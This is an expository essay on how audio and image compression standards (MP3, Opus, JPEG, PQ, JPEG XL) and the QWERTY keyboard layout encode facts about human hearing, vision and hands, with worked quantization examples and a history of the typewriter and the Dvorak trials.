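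The ITU lists spectral band replication and parametric stereo among the later extensions to AAC. In spectral band replication, the encoder stores the lower frequencies normally but keeps only a rough outline of the higher ones, which the decoder fills in by copying from the lower frequencies. The method relies on listeners not hearing the fine structure of high-frequency sounds.

An Opus decoder contains more information about hearing than an MP3 decoder does. The Opus encoder and decoder both work out how to divide the bits between frequency bands, starting from the same built-in table, so the standard fixes part of the judgement about what matters to listeners. Opus also stores the energy of each band separately from its detail. When bits are scarce, the decoder can fill a band with noise of the right strength, which suggests that people notice missing energy more than wrong detail. Opus's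 speech method relies largely on how the human throat and mouth shape sound, so someone using it to learn about hearing could mistake a fact about voices for one about ears.

### The listeners behind the numbers

The best-known measurements of this kind are the equal-loudness contours in the international standard ISO 226. They show how strong a tone must be at each frequency to sound as loud as a given tone at 1,000 Hz. For instance, a 100 Hz tone must be about 64 dB to sound as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 40 dB. The contours apply to people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing, listening to pure tones from straight ahead in a space without echoes.

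Early editions relied on measurements that Robinson and Dadson published in 1956. The 2003 revision combined newer experiments from several countries and raised some low-frequency values by as much as 15 dB. Someone using an older edition would have concluded that people hear bass notes as considerably louder than they do. The 2023 revision changed the contours by less than 1 dB, so the current values are probably close to the truth for this group of listeners. MP3's example models did not need updating because they use the threshold in quiet, not the loudness contours.

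Engineers also tested encoders on people, because laboratory measurements of tones and noise could not guarantee that compressed music would sound right. *Transform coding of audio signals using perceptual noise criteria* (1988), from Bell Labs, reports a formal test in which listeners could not distinguish the original from a copy compressed using masking, at 128,000 bits per second for one channel. The recordings contained nothing above 15,000 Hz. Theile, Stoll and Brandenburg (1993), in *Datenreduktionsverfahren für hochwertige Tonsignale*, trace the European work on masking to groups in Eindhoven, Erlangen, Munich and Rennes in the early 1980s. According to Hydrogenaudio, an online wiki about audio compression, most music in MP3 files becomes indistinguishable from the original at 160,000 to 224,000 bits per second.

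Jonathan Sterne's history *MP3: The Meaning of a Format* (2012) begins much earlier, with telephone companies that studied hearing to find out how little of a voice they needed to transmit. Sterne also describes the tests in Stockholm in 1990 and 1991, in which the standards committee compared rival encoders using expert listeners and a small collection of difficult recordings. Brandenburg had already tuned his encoder with Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied song "Tom's Diner", in which errors are easy to hear. Sterne argues that the format's imagined listener reflects the training and taste of particular people. This is persuasive for the choice of which errors to tolerate, but less so for the masking curves, because critical bands do not depend on a listener's taste.

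### Predicting the ear from natural sounds

According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems have adapted to represent the signals around them with as little redundancy as possible. This roughly implies that any animal that listened to the natural world would evolve something like critical bands. If that is right, a reasoner might not need MP3 to learn about them.

Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, wrote a program that represented sound as a series of brief events. Each event was a copy of one of 30 short waveforms, with its own timing and strength. The waveforms began as random noise. Without any information about ears, the program repeatedly adjusted them so that a few events could reproduce recorded English speech as accurately as possible.

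The waveforms developed sharp beginnings and gradual decays, and the higher-pitched ones covered wider ranges of frequency. Smith and Lewicki compared them with the responses of nerve fibres in cats. Of the 30 waveforms, 25 had a correlation above 0.8 with a fibre's response, and the other five had correlations above 0.5. At low bit rates, the code also reproduced speech about twice as faithfully as two standard mathematical methods.

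In a 2006 paper in *Nature*, Smith and Lewicki extended this work to natural sounds as well as speech. In their commentary *Efficiency measures*, DeWeese and Zador (2006) point out that the best code depends on the collection of sounds. Someone limited to four words for musical instruments would choose different words for a rock band than for an orchestra.

This dependence weakens the argument, because researchers can choose the collection of sounds. Guevara Erra and Gervain (2016), in *The Efficient Coding of Speech*, explain that brief sounds such as snapping twigs produce one kind of filter and animal calls another. Only a mixture of the two matches the auditory nerve. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) reports that the best fit required a particular mix of animal calls and two types of environmental sound, although speech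 alone did just as well. Speech is a questionable substitute, since it may have evolved to suit existing ears. Its match with the ear could then show that people talk in a way they can hear, without showing that the ear had to be that way.

Later tests have had mixed results. Stilp and Assgari (2015) objected that the early work on speech used only American English, which has about 40 of the more than 800 speech sounds in the world's languages. They repeated the analysis with 14 languages and reported that the results extended the original finding. Guevara Erra and Gervain compared seven languages and found that the best filters varied, mainly with the types of consonant each language used. He et al. analysed 4.8 hours of natural sound and found that filters that widen with frequency even out the sound's power, which is normally concentrated at low frequencies. Because they began with a model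 of the ear, their result shows an advantage of the ear's design but not that evolution had to produce it.

Efficient coding therefore plausibly explains the shape of the ear's filters and how they widen. It explains much less about the other facts that MP3 depends on. Smith and Lewicki scaled every recording to the same maximum, so their results cannot predict the threshold in quiet. They also chose the number of filters themselves. Their waveforms match only the linear part of the ear's response, so they do not account for how masking spreads further as sounds get louder. Such models also cannot explain why the tuning of auditory neurons changes with the sounds an animal is hearing, according to *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics*.

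Because of these gaps, a reasoner would learn more from some parts of the standard than from others. Suppose it already thought that 80 per cent of species with good hearing would use bands that widen with frequency. Finding such bands in a decoder would give a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.8, or about 0.3 bits, in favour of ears like those of mammals. The frequency of greatest sensitivity would be more informative. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of five octaves, locating it to within a third of an octave would supply log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits.

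Even the filter shapes may be harder to predict than Smith and Lewicki's results suggest. Terashima and Furukawa (2018), in *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment*, obtained the same match with clean recordings of voices. But when they used voices recorded in natural surroundings, or added simulated echoes to clean recordings, the best filters were much more sharply tuned than the auditory nerve. Ears evolved among echoes, so a reasoner that worked from realistic recordings would expect the makers' hearing to be much more sharply tuned than it is, and MP3's bands to be narrower than they are.

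## Image compression and the limits of human sight

JPEG, the most widely used format for photographs, discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, as MP3 does, but it provides more direct evidence of what people can perceive. An MP3 decoder has no table of hearing thresholds, whereas ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), which defines JPEG, requires a complete file to include the table that controlled how much detail the encoder discarded. The best-known table comes from 1980s experiments on what people could see on television monitors.

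### How JPEG stores a picture

The encoder usually begins by converting red, green and blue into a brightness value Y, using a formula like the one for television, and two colour differences. Cb is blue minus brightness and Cr is red minus brightness, each scaled to a convenient range. Apart from a constant offset, the decoder reverses the conversion with:

R = Y + 1.402 Cr

B = Y + 1.772 Cb

The multipliers equal 2(1 − 0.299) and 2(1 − 0.114), where 0.299 and 0.114 are the weights of red and blue in the brightness formula. Someone with a decoder could therefore recover these two weights and subtract them from 1 to get green's.

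Many encoders then store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Often they keep one value of Cb and one of Cr for each square of four pixels, so the square needs six numbers instead of twelve. People see fine differences in brightness much better than fine differences in colour, so they rarely notice the loss.

Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT describes a block as a mixture of 64 wavy patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. If s(x, y) is the value in column x and row y, the amount of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is:

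S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

The sum covers all 64 values, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other frequencies. The pattern goes through u/2 cycles across the block and v/2 cycles down it.

So far, the DCT has lost nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each of the 64 amounts by its own quantization step and rounds the result to a whole number. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), which is Annex K of the standard, contains an example table of steps for brightness. Its first row, for patterns that vary only from left to right, is:

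16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61

Finally, the encoder lists the rounded numbers from coarse patterns to fine ones and gives common sequences short codes. Most of the numbers for fine patterns have been rounded to zero, so a single code can often stand for the rest of the block.

For example, a block might have eight identical rows that cross a soft edge from dark to light, with the values 60, 64, 70, 90, 130, 150, 152 and 148. The values don't change from top to bottom, so the block contains only the eight left-to-right patterns.

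| Frequency u | Amount | Step | Stored number | Amount after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −160.0 | 16 | −10 | −160 |
| 1 | −299.4 | 11 | −27 | −297 |
| 2 | −17.8 | 10 | −2 | −20 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −16.2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.3 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

Four nonzero numbers now describe 64 pixels. The decoder rebuilds each row as 63, 61, 69, 95, 128, 150, 153, 147, so the largest error is 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

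The steps also leave traces in a picture that has been decoded and saved in an uncompressed format. Applying the DCT to its blocks would give amounts that cluster near multiples of the steps, much as the rainfall readings at Cloverdale cluster at multiples of 0.05 inch. People in a decoding contest have found traces of JPEG in unlabelled data.

The block size was chosen to suit the content of images and the computing required, not the limits of the eye. *JPEG-1 standard 25 years* (Hudson, Léger and colleagues, 2018), a history by members of the original team, explains that 4×4 blocks missed similarities between neighbouring pixels. At the television resolution of the time, 16×16 blocks often took in unrelated parts of the scene and needed more computing for no gain.

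### Why unequal steps suggest a viewer

A designer who wanted only to keep the pixel values as accurate as possible would not have chosen the steps in Annex K, and we can show this without knowing anything about eyes.

Let q be the step for some frequency. Rounding errors are spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2, so their average square is q²/12. If the steps are small compared with the amounts they divide, halving a step costs one extra bit per number, and the cost for that frequency is about:

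bits = h − log₂ q

Here h depends on how much the pattern's amount varies from block to block, and therefore on the scene. Suppose whoever judges the picture weights squared errors at each frequency by w. The designer then wants to minimize the total of w q²/12 for a given number of bits.

Make one step larger by a tiny fraction and another smaller by the same fraction. The number of bits stays the same, whatever the two values of h. The weighted error at the first frequency rises in proportion to its w q², and the error at the second falls in proportion to its own w q². If the steps are already the best possible, no such exchange can help, so w q² must be the same at every frequency. Therefore:

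q ∝ 1/√w

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) preserves total squared error, so a designer who counted every pixel error equally would weight all frequencies equally and give them equal quantization steps, whatever the picture shows. Unequal steps therefore show that the designer weighted errors at some frequencies more heavily than at others.

In the first row of the Annex K table, the weight at frequency 2 is about 37 times the weight at frequency 7, since (61/10)² ≈ 37. By the same formulas, a uniform step of about 23 would have used the same number of bits for these eight frequencies and cut their total squared error by slightly more than half. The designers accepted the larger error to protect the coarser patterns.

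The argument's weak point is its assumption that the steps are small. In the example above, any step of 33 or more would have reduced the amount at frequency 5 to zero, so that block gives no reason to prefer a step of 40 to one of 400. When most fine patterns round to zero anyway, large steps for them discard little information, regardless of what people can see. Highly detailed pictures and files saved at high quality would provide better evidence. ISO/IEC notes that halving all the example values usually makes the picture nearly indistinguishable from the original, and halving them leaves their ratios unchanged.

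The weights could also reflect something other than human sight. Noise from a camera's sensor can hide fine detail, so an engineer might store that detail coarsely even in images meant for a machine. Some human viewers need fine detail, and Hudson and colleagues warn against coarse steps at high frequencies for medical images, where a doctor may be looking for fine lines in a chest X-ray.

### Comparison with measured contrast sensitivity

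The weights in JPEG come from measurements of human vision. Laboratories in Germany, France and Denmark measured the smallest amplitude at which each of the 64 patterns became visible under standard viewing conditions, and used that amplitude as the pattern's step. The steps are therefore inversely proportional to contrast sensitivity, a measure of how faint a pattern of a given fineness can be and still be seen. They also follow the rule derived above, with √w as the sensitivity, although the laboratories did not need the derivation.

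An independent model allows a comparison. In 1993, Ahumada, Watson and Peterson combined their earlier work on the visibility of JPEG errors into a formula for the threshold T at each frequency f, in cycles per degree of the visual field:

log T = log b, if f is at most f₀

log T = log b + k (log f − log f₀)², if f is larger

For an average screen brightness of 40 candelas per square metre, their parameters give f₀ as about 4.7 cycles per degree and k as about 1.7. To apply the formula to JPEG, one has to know the angle W that a pixel covers at the viewer's eye, in degrees. A left-to-right pattern with frequency number u then has:

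f = u/(16W)

Ahumada and colleagues calculated a table for pixels of 0.028 degrees. The last column below gives the results of their formula for pixels of 0.019 degrees, with everything else unchanged.

| Frequency u | Step in Annex K | Relative sensitivity it implies | Model, 0.028° pixels | Model, 0.019° pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.63 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 11 | 12 |
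| 3 | 16 | 0.63 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.42 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.25 | 19 | 35 |
| 6 | 51 | 0.20 | 25 | 51 |
| 7 | 61 | 0.16 | 32 | 72 |

With pixels 0.028 degrees wide, the model agrees with the standard for coarse patterns but gives only about half the standard's step for the finest ones. Changing only the pixel size, to 0.019 degrees, brings the model close to the standard for most of the row. Pixels look that small from about 3,000 pixel widths away, or a little over four screen widths for a television picture 720 pixels wide. This doesn't prove that the observers sat at that distance, because the pixel size can be adjusted to improve the match.

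The comparison also shows that a reasoner could get the shape of the sensitivity curve from the table, but would have to assume a viewing distance to find its position. JPEG frequencies are in cycles per pixel, whereas acuity is measured in cycles per degree. Viewers with half the acuity who sat half as far from the screen would therefore have produced the same table.

CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, defines a reference pixel that covers about 0.0213 degrees, the angle of a pixel 1/96 inch wide seen from a nominal arm's length of 28 inches. Image files seldom record this angle, but the newer format JPEG XL can store a picture's recommended size in these pixels, according to *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (Sneyers, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025).

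Even with the right distance, the table does not reach the limit of human sight. Hudson and colleagues estimate that a person with extremely good eyesight can resolve about 100 microradians, or 0.006 degrees, which is less than a third of the width of a 0.019-degree pixel. The steps cover frequencies at which sensitivity is falling but has not yet reached zero.

### Oddities in the table

The first step in the row is 16 and the second is 11, a ratio of 1.45. Much of this difference comes from the arithmetic of the DCT, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people are less sensitive to a uniform change in brightness than to a gentle wave. For the same coefficient, a wave's peak is √2 times that of the uniform pattern, so equal peaks would require steps in the ratio 1.41 to 1.

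Other irregularities probably come from the experiments. The largest step in the full table is 121, but the finest pattern, in the bottom right corner, has a step of only 99. Taken literally, these values would mean that the eye is more sensitive to the finest pattern than to some coarser ones. In the Ahumada model, the steps keep growing towards that corner. At frequency 5, the step is 40 for left-to-right patterns and 24 for top-to-bottom ones. The makers may have seen vertical detail better, or the monitor may have blurred one direction more than the other.

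The JPEG standard also leaves out things its designers knew about vision. They found that people tolerate larger errors in dark areas, so they tried using coarser steps for dark blocks. But the boundaries between blocks with different steps became annoying, and compression hardly improved. JPEG therefore uses the same steps for light and dark blocks, which could lead someone to infer wrongly that brightness makes no difference to what people see.

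The table in Annex K is an example, and the standard has no default table because the best choice depends on the pictures, the display and the viewing conditions. Adobe Photoshop has its own tables for different quality levels. *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* describes how to calculate a table for each picture, taking into account how the picture's light and detail hide errors. Such tables partly reflect the scene, so anyone using them to infer the limits of human sight would need to average over many pictures. Other programs scale the Annex K table up or down, so their files add no independent evidence about sight.

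### Colour at lower resolution

Annex K also has a table for colour, but it is less informative than it looks. Its first row is 17, 18, 24, 47, followed by four 99s. Of the 64 entries, 51 are 99, which looks like a value chosen to fill the space. The other 13 are symmetrical about the diagonal, so only eight of them are independent. The symmetry is suspicious because the table is for colour stored at half the horizontal resolution. The same frequency number means a pattern twice as coarse from left to right as from top to bottom, so careful measurements would probably have given different steps for the two directions.

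In the model by Ahumada and colleagues, sensitivity to colour differences begins to fall at a quarter of the frequency at which sensitivity to brightness does. The calculated first steps are 21 for Cr and 45 for Cb, so people tolerate larger errors in the blue difference than in the red one. Annex K uses one table for both Cr and Cb.

Halving the resolution of colour horizontally and vertically has nearly the same effect as deleting all but the coarsest quarter of the colour patterns. A reasoner that saw this in file after file could infer that the makers gave little weight to fine colour detail. But the cause could instead be the camera, since pictures taken through a Bayer filter have less fine colour detail to lose.

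### The PQ brightness curve

JPEG does not include a formula for human vision. Later engineers built one into PQ, short for perceptual quantizer, a curve for video with a wide range of brightness. Engineers at Dolby derived it from Peter Barten's model of contrast sensitivity, and it became a standard in 2014. PQ turns a stored value E between 0 and 1 into an amount of light L, in candelas per square metre:

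p = E^(1/78.84375)

L = 10,000 × ((p − 0.8359375)/(18.8515625 − 18.6875 p))^(1/0.1593017578125)

If p is below 0.8359375, L is zero. The long decimals are fractions that are convenient for computers, such as 3,424/4,096 for 0.8359375, rather than precise measurements of the eye. The engineers chose them to make the curve follow Barten's predictions.

The aim was to make each step in brightness between neighbouring values about as large as possible without being visible. With 12 bits per value, one step changes the light by about 0.24 per cent at 100 candelas per square metre and 0.93 per cent at 0.1. From this, one could infer that the makers were worse at seeing small contrasts in dim light. Just over half of the stored values describe light below 100 candelas per square metre, the lowest 1 per cent of the range.

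PQ is better evidence about human sight than sRGB for two reasons. The sRGB curve suits both the eye and the cathode-ray tube, whereas no display technology would explain the shape of PQ. PQ also specifies absolute amounts of light, which the definition of the candela connects to physics. The number of bits can still mislead, because much PQ video uses 10 bits instead of 12, which makes the steps in brightness four times as large. Someone who assumed these steps were just too small to see would underestimate how sensitive the makers' eyes were.

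PQ's designers based its curve on the eye's sensitivity to whichever pattern it sees best at each light level. The formula doesn't record how fine that pattern was. JPEG's table therefore complements PQ, because it describes how sensitivity changes with frequency (the fineness of the pattern), while PQ describes how it changes with light.

### The XYB colours of JPEG XL

JPEG XL comes closer than any of these formats to including the cones themselves. The *Committee Draft of JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2019) defines a set of values called LMS as "representing the response of cones in the human eye". For lossy compression, the encoder normally converts amounts of red, green and blue light into such values:

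L = 0.3 R + 0.622 G + 0.078 B + b

M = 0.23 R + 0.692 G + 0.078 B + b

S = 0.243 R + 0.205 G + 0.552 B + b

The constant b, about 0.0038, stands for the spontaneous activity of visual pigments in the dark. The encoder takes the cube root of each value and subtracts the cube root of b, which gives L′, M′ and S′. It then forms the three channels that give XYB its name:

X = (L′ − M′)/2

Y = (L′ + M′)/2

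B = S′

X runs from green to red, and Y is brightness. In practice, the format stores B as its difference from Y, so all greys have a value of zero in both colour channels.

The brightness channel leaves out the S cones because pixels are so small. Older colour models are based on experiments with patches at least two degrees wide, where S cones contribute noticeably to brightness. A CSS pixel is about 94 times narrower than a two-degree patch, and the centre of the retina, which sees such small details, has very few S cones. Sneyers and colleagues credit Jyrki Alakuijala with noticing this difference, which lets the encoder store fine blue–yellow detail more coarsely.

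Unlike MP3's model of hearing, this model of vision is in the decoder, because the decoder has to reverse the conversion. The equations express the cone responses directly in terms of red, green and blue light, but they are an approximation designed for compression. In them, red light contributes 24 per cent of the S value for white, although real S cones hardly respond to long wavelengths. A reasoner that used the equations to fill in the unknown matrix in the colour standards would therefore get the S curve badly wrong.

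The conclusion that L and M are similar is more reliable. Full-strength red gives an X of about 0.028 and full-strength green about −0.015, while white has a Y of 0.845, so an encoder has to store X in much finer steps than Y to keep reds and greens apart. The narrow range of X suggests that the makers' red–green vision depended on a small difference between two receptors that respond to nearly the same light.

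### What optics and natural scenes can predict

Any eye must lose sensitivity to fine patterns, because light spreads as it passes through a pupil. The finest pattern that can get through has a frequency of D/λ cycles per radian, where D is the pupil's diameter and λ the wavelength. For a pupil of 2 millimetres and light of 555 nanometres, this is about 63 cycles per degree, close to the usual figure of 60 for the limit of human sight. Receptors also have a finite size, and human receptors are spaced about finely enough to match the optics. A reasoner that already knew JPEG's makers had eyes could have predicted the rising steps in JPEG's table from these limits alone.

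Natural scenes explain more of the curve. In typical scenes, the strength of a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, while the random arrival of photons adds noise at all frequencies. The efficient coding argument that applies to hearing implies that an eye should boost fine patterns to even out the signal, but only until noise swamps them. This predicts that sensitivity rises and then falls as frequency increases, as human sensitivity does, and that contrast vision is worse in dim light, where there are fewer photons. Researchers have looked for similar curves in vision models trained on photographs.

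JPEG's table is weak evidence for the rising part, since the difference between neighboring steps of 10 and 11 means little. Ahumada and colleagues left the rise out of their formula so that moving away from the screen would not make new errors visible.

The position of the curve is much harder to predict, because it depends on the size of the eye and how the animal uses it. A cat's limit is below 10 cycles per degree, and a large eagle's is about 140. Barten's model has the same division. It calculates the effects of optics and photons from physics, but he fitted its values for noise and inhibition in the nervous system to human observers.

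Suppose the makers' limit could lie anywhere in a range of seven octaves, with every octave equally likely. Narrowing it to a half-octave range would provide log₂ 14, or about 3.8, bits of information. If the viewing distance were uncertain by a factor of eight, or three octaves, this would fall to about log₂(7/3), or 1.2, bits.

Colour storage also reflects both optics and primate evolution. A simple lens cannot focus all wavelengths at once, so an eye focused on yellow light sees blurred blue, and packing its centre with S cones would be wasteful. That makes the coarse storage of blue detail fairly predictable for animals with eyes like ours. The narrow X channel is not predictable in the same way, because it results from a gene duplication in the ancestors of Old World monkeys and apes. Birds have four widely separated cone types, so a format designed for their vision would not need this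 channel.

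## Keyboard layouts, human hands and the history of the typewriter

A keyboard's shape has to suit its users' hands, but its letters could go in almost any order. The usual order is QWERTY, named after the first six letters of the top row. This order contains much more information than the shape does, but most of it is about the English language and nineteenth-century machines.

### What the shape shows

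On most full-sized keyboards, the centres of neighbouring keys are about 19 millimetres apart. Someone studying a technical drawing could infer that people pressed the keys with tips not much wider than that. The space bar is much wider than the other keys and lies below them, which suits a thumb resting on its side. There is a Shift key at each end, and a typist holds one down while pressing another key. This suggests two hands, because a single hand would gain little from a second Shift key. The drawing would not show how many fingers each hand had.

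Some of the computer keyboard's shape comes from the typewriter. Each row of keys is offset slightly from the one above because typewriters needed room for the levers under the keys, and computer keyboards have kept this offset even though they have no levers. The British Academy's article *How the QWERTY keyboard shapes the way we communicate* explains that the Shift key once moved part of the typewriter so that the same key could print a capital or a small letter. The compact block of rows may also have a mechanical origin. Christopher Latham Sholes, the Milwaukee printer who led the development of QWERTY, first tried keys in a single row like a piano's. Yasuoka (2016), in *QWERTY Keyboards as Office Equipments*, reports that this was just workable with 11 keys, but on a wider keyboard the wires that connected the keys to the type went slack.

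Phones use the same letter order on much smaller keys, which many people press with their thumbs. Someone studying only a phone keyboard would probably underestimate the size of human fingertips.

### From the telegraph to QWERTY

*On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) traces the layout through letters, patents and surviving machines. Sholes and his partners sent their first machine to a telegraph college in Chicago in 1868. The machine had 28 keys and resembled a printing telegraph that the college already used. The letters ran from A to N in one direction and from O to Z in the other.

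Telegraph operators wanted to type messages as they heard them in Morse code, so Sholes added numerals in 1870. Yasuoka and Yasuoka think he also moved the vowels to an upper row at this stage, although they had to reconstruct this keyboard from indirect evidence. Later that year, a telegraph company promised to buy several machines but demanded changes to the layout. By 1872, when *Scientific American* printed a picture of the keyboard, half the letters had moved.

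Yasuoka and Yasuoka suggest that Morse code explains some of these moves. In the American version of the code, Z sounded almost the same as S followed by E. Operators sometimes had to wait for the next letters to know which was correct, so having S close to both Z and E, as it is on QWERTY, would have helped. No document from the time confirms this conjecture.

The gun manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873. Its mechanics moved R to the top row, where the full stop had been, and Sholes insisted on moving Y towards the centre. In 1882 a new sales company swapped C and X and moved M next to N, which produced the modern order. Yasuoka and Yasuoka attribute these last changes to an attempt to avoid existing patents.

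### Jamming typebars

The best-known explanation of QWERTY is that it prevented jams. Each key moved a typebar, a metal strip with a letter on its end. The 44 typebars hung in a ring and swung up to strike the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. Neighbouring typebars tended to collide if they rose in quick succession. By this account, Sholes therefore separated the letters that most often occur together in English.

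Yasuoka and Yasuoka checked this story against the positions of the typebars in the original model. The typebars for T and H, the most common letter pair, are 180 degrees apart on the ring, but those for E and R, the next most common, are only 16 degrees apart. They consider this evidence against the story.

The angle between the E and R typebars is less of a problem than it looks. The ring held 44 typebars, spaced about 8 degrees apart, so there was one typebar between E and R. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay reports that his repeated trials on an 1896 Remington confirmed that a gap of one typebar was enough.

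A list of common pairs would not have helped Sholes much. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculates that a random arrangement would have had a better than even chance of separating a dozen such pairs, and that alphabetical order would have separated all the most common ones. Kay proposes that Sholes chose which letters to put side by side. He had 26 letters and only 18 other characters to put between them, so some letters had to be neighbours. On the original QWERTY machine, the neighbours were pairs such as X and F or V and G, which almost never occur in English words.

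Kay tested this by counting how often neighbouring typebars would strike one after the other in typing the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds a figure for the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s.

| Layout | Neighbouring typebars in succession | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 1,000 words |
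| Dvorak | 2,358 | 61 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 26 words |

These counts are based on the assumption that letters from two rows of keys alternate regularly around the ring. Yasuoka and Yasuoka found that the real arrangement was less regular, with the typebars for 3 and 4 side by side.

The low figure for QWERTY also does not prove that Sholes was trying to prevent jams. Of the 40 common letter pairs in Kay's lists, 35 include a vowel. E, U, I and O are all in the top letter row, where numerals separate their typebars from those of other letters. If Sholes had moved these vowels up for some other reason, he would have prevented many jams by accident.

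Galbraith and Kay looked for Sholes's reasons for the keyboard layout in about 600 letters and other papers belonging to his partner, James Densmore. They found only a few minor references to the keyboard and none that explained it. They interpret the lack of an explanation as a sign that the layout was a trade secret, but we would also expect it if there was no secret.

Both explanations could be partly right. The risk of jamming would have ruled out many layouts, but Galbraith and Kay acknowledge that swapping V and J, for example, would have worked about as well. Telegraph operators, Remington's mechanics and patent law could have settled many of the details.

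The evidence is much clearer against the popular claim that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. His early customers had to keep up with someone sending Morse code, and in 1877 he worried about machines that lost a twelfth of a second per letter.

### Lock-in and the Dvorak trials

Typewriter designs soon changed, but the QWERTY layout remained. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it the standard example of path dependence, in which remote and partly accidental events strongly influence an outcome. In the early 1880s the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival machines had no typebars to jam. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

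David attributes this to the way machines and typists depended on each other. An office needed typists who knew its keyboard, so a layout became more attractive to employers and students as more people used it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn their skills, so it made economic sense to adapt the machines to the typists.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. The first draw changes the chance of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, but the thousandth hardly changes it. In a version where the advantage of being popular grows without limit, one colour eventually takes over, but nobody can predict which.

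David also argued that the industry had locked itself into the wrong system. August Dvorak, a professor of education, had patented a layout in 1936 that put the most common letters in the middle row, and a wartime US Navy trial reported that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. They retell their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which gives these results for typists who switched:

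| Trial | Training on Dvorak | Speed compared with earlier QWERTY speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster |
| Earle Strong, 1956 | over 100 hours | about equal |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | at best 2.4% slower |

The Navy result is unreliable. Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the trial himself. The 14 typists began at only 32 words a minute, so they had plenty of room to improve whichever keyboard they used. A comparison group that retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent, but the report calculated that gain from averages of the first four and last four tests, while for the Dvorak group it used only the first and last tests. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half.

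Strong's trial for the US government was better controlled. Once ten typists had regained their old speed on Dvorak, they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. But twenty typists is a small sample, and all of them already knew QWERTY. The trial is good evidence about how much retraining a switch takes, but weaker evidence about which layout suits hands better. Ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent.

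*Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* (Kay, 2013) argues that Dvorak would have lost even if it had been available in the 1870s, because it would have jammed the machines of the time. This is convincing for Dvorak but does not show that QWERTY was inevitable, since a layout with V and J swapped might also have won. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) cites a laboratory experiment in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never became stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. The experiment casts doubt on lock-in as a general rule, although changing platforms in a laboratory is presumably easier than relearning to type.

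For inferring facts about human hands from a keyboard layout, the size of Dvorak's advantage matters more than who was right about markets. If two very different layouts suit hands almost equally well, we can learn little about hands from the choice between them.

### What the 88 bits describe

There are 26! ways to arrange 26 letters on 26 keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If all of them were equally likely beforehand, learning which one people used would provide:

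log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits

The 88 bits are far more than we could learn about fingers from decimal notation, but nearly all of them describe where particular letters go. Shuffling the labels on the keys would completely change those bits, even if the same hands pressed the keys.

The middle row of the keyboard contains D, F, G, H, J, K and L in alphabetical order, which suggests that the layout developed from an earlier alphabetical one. Seven letters arranged at random would be in alphabetical order one time in 5,040 (7!), so the sequence provides up to 12.3 bits of evidence for that origin.

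The top row contains all the letters of "typewriter", and David repeats a story that this helped salesmen type the product's name quickly. Kay calculates that the letters had about a 1 in 5,500 chance of all landing there at random, which would be 12.4 bits. Yasuoka and Yasuoka reply that the machine's full name was the "Sholes & Glidden Type-Writer", and that demonstrators impressed customers by taking down Morse code or dictation.

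The calculation also assumes that every letter was equally likely to end up in any row. If E, Y, U, I and O were already in the top row for another reason, the chance that T, P, W and R would join them rises to 1 in 1,200. Yasuoka and Yasuoka think telegraph customers also had reasons to want T and W there. If so, only P and R were left to chance, with a probability of 1 in 57, or 5.8 bits. Anyone who noticed the word only after seeing the row should discount the evidence further, because "proprietor" and "repertoire" can also be typed on that row.

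Very little of the information is about hands. A reasoner might assume that the makers put their most common letters where the fingers could reach them most easily. Standard counts of letters in English give these shares:

| Keys | QWERTY | Dvorak |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 51% | 21% |
| Middle row | 34% | 71% |
| Bottom row | 15% | 8% |
| Left hand | 59% | 43% |
| Right hand | 41% | 57% |

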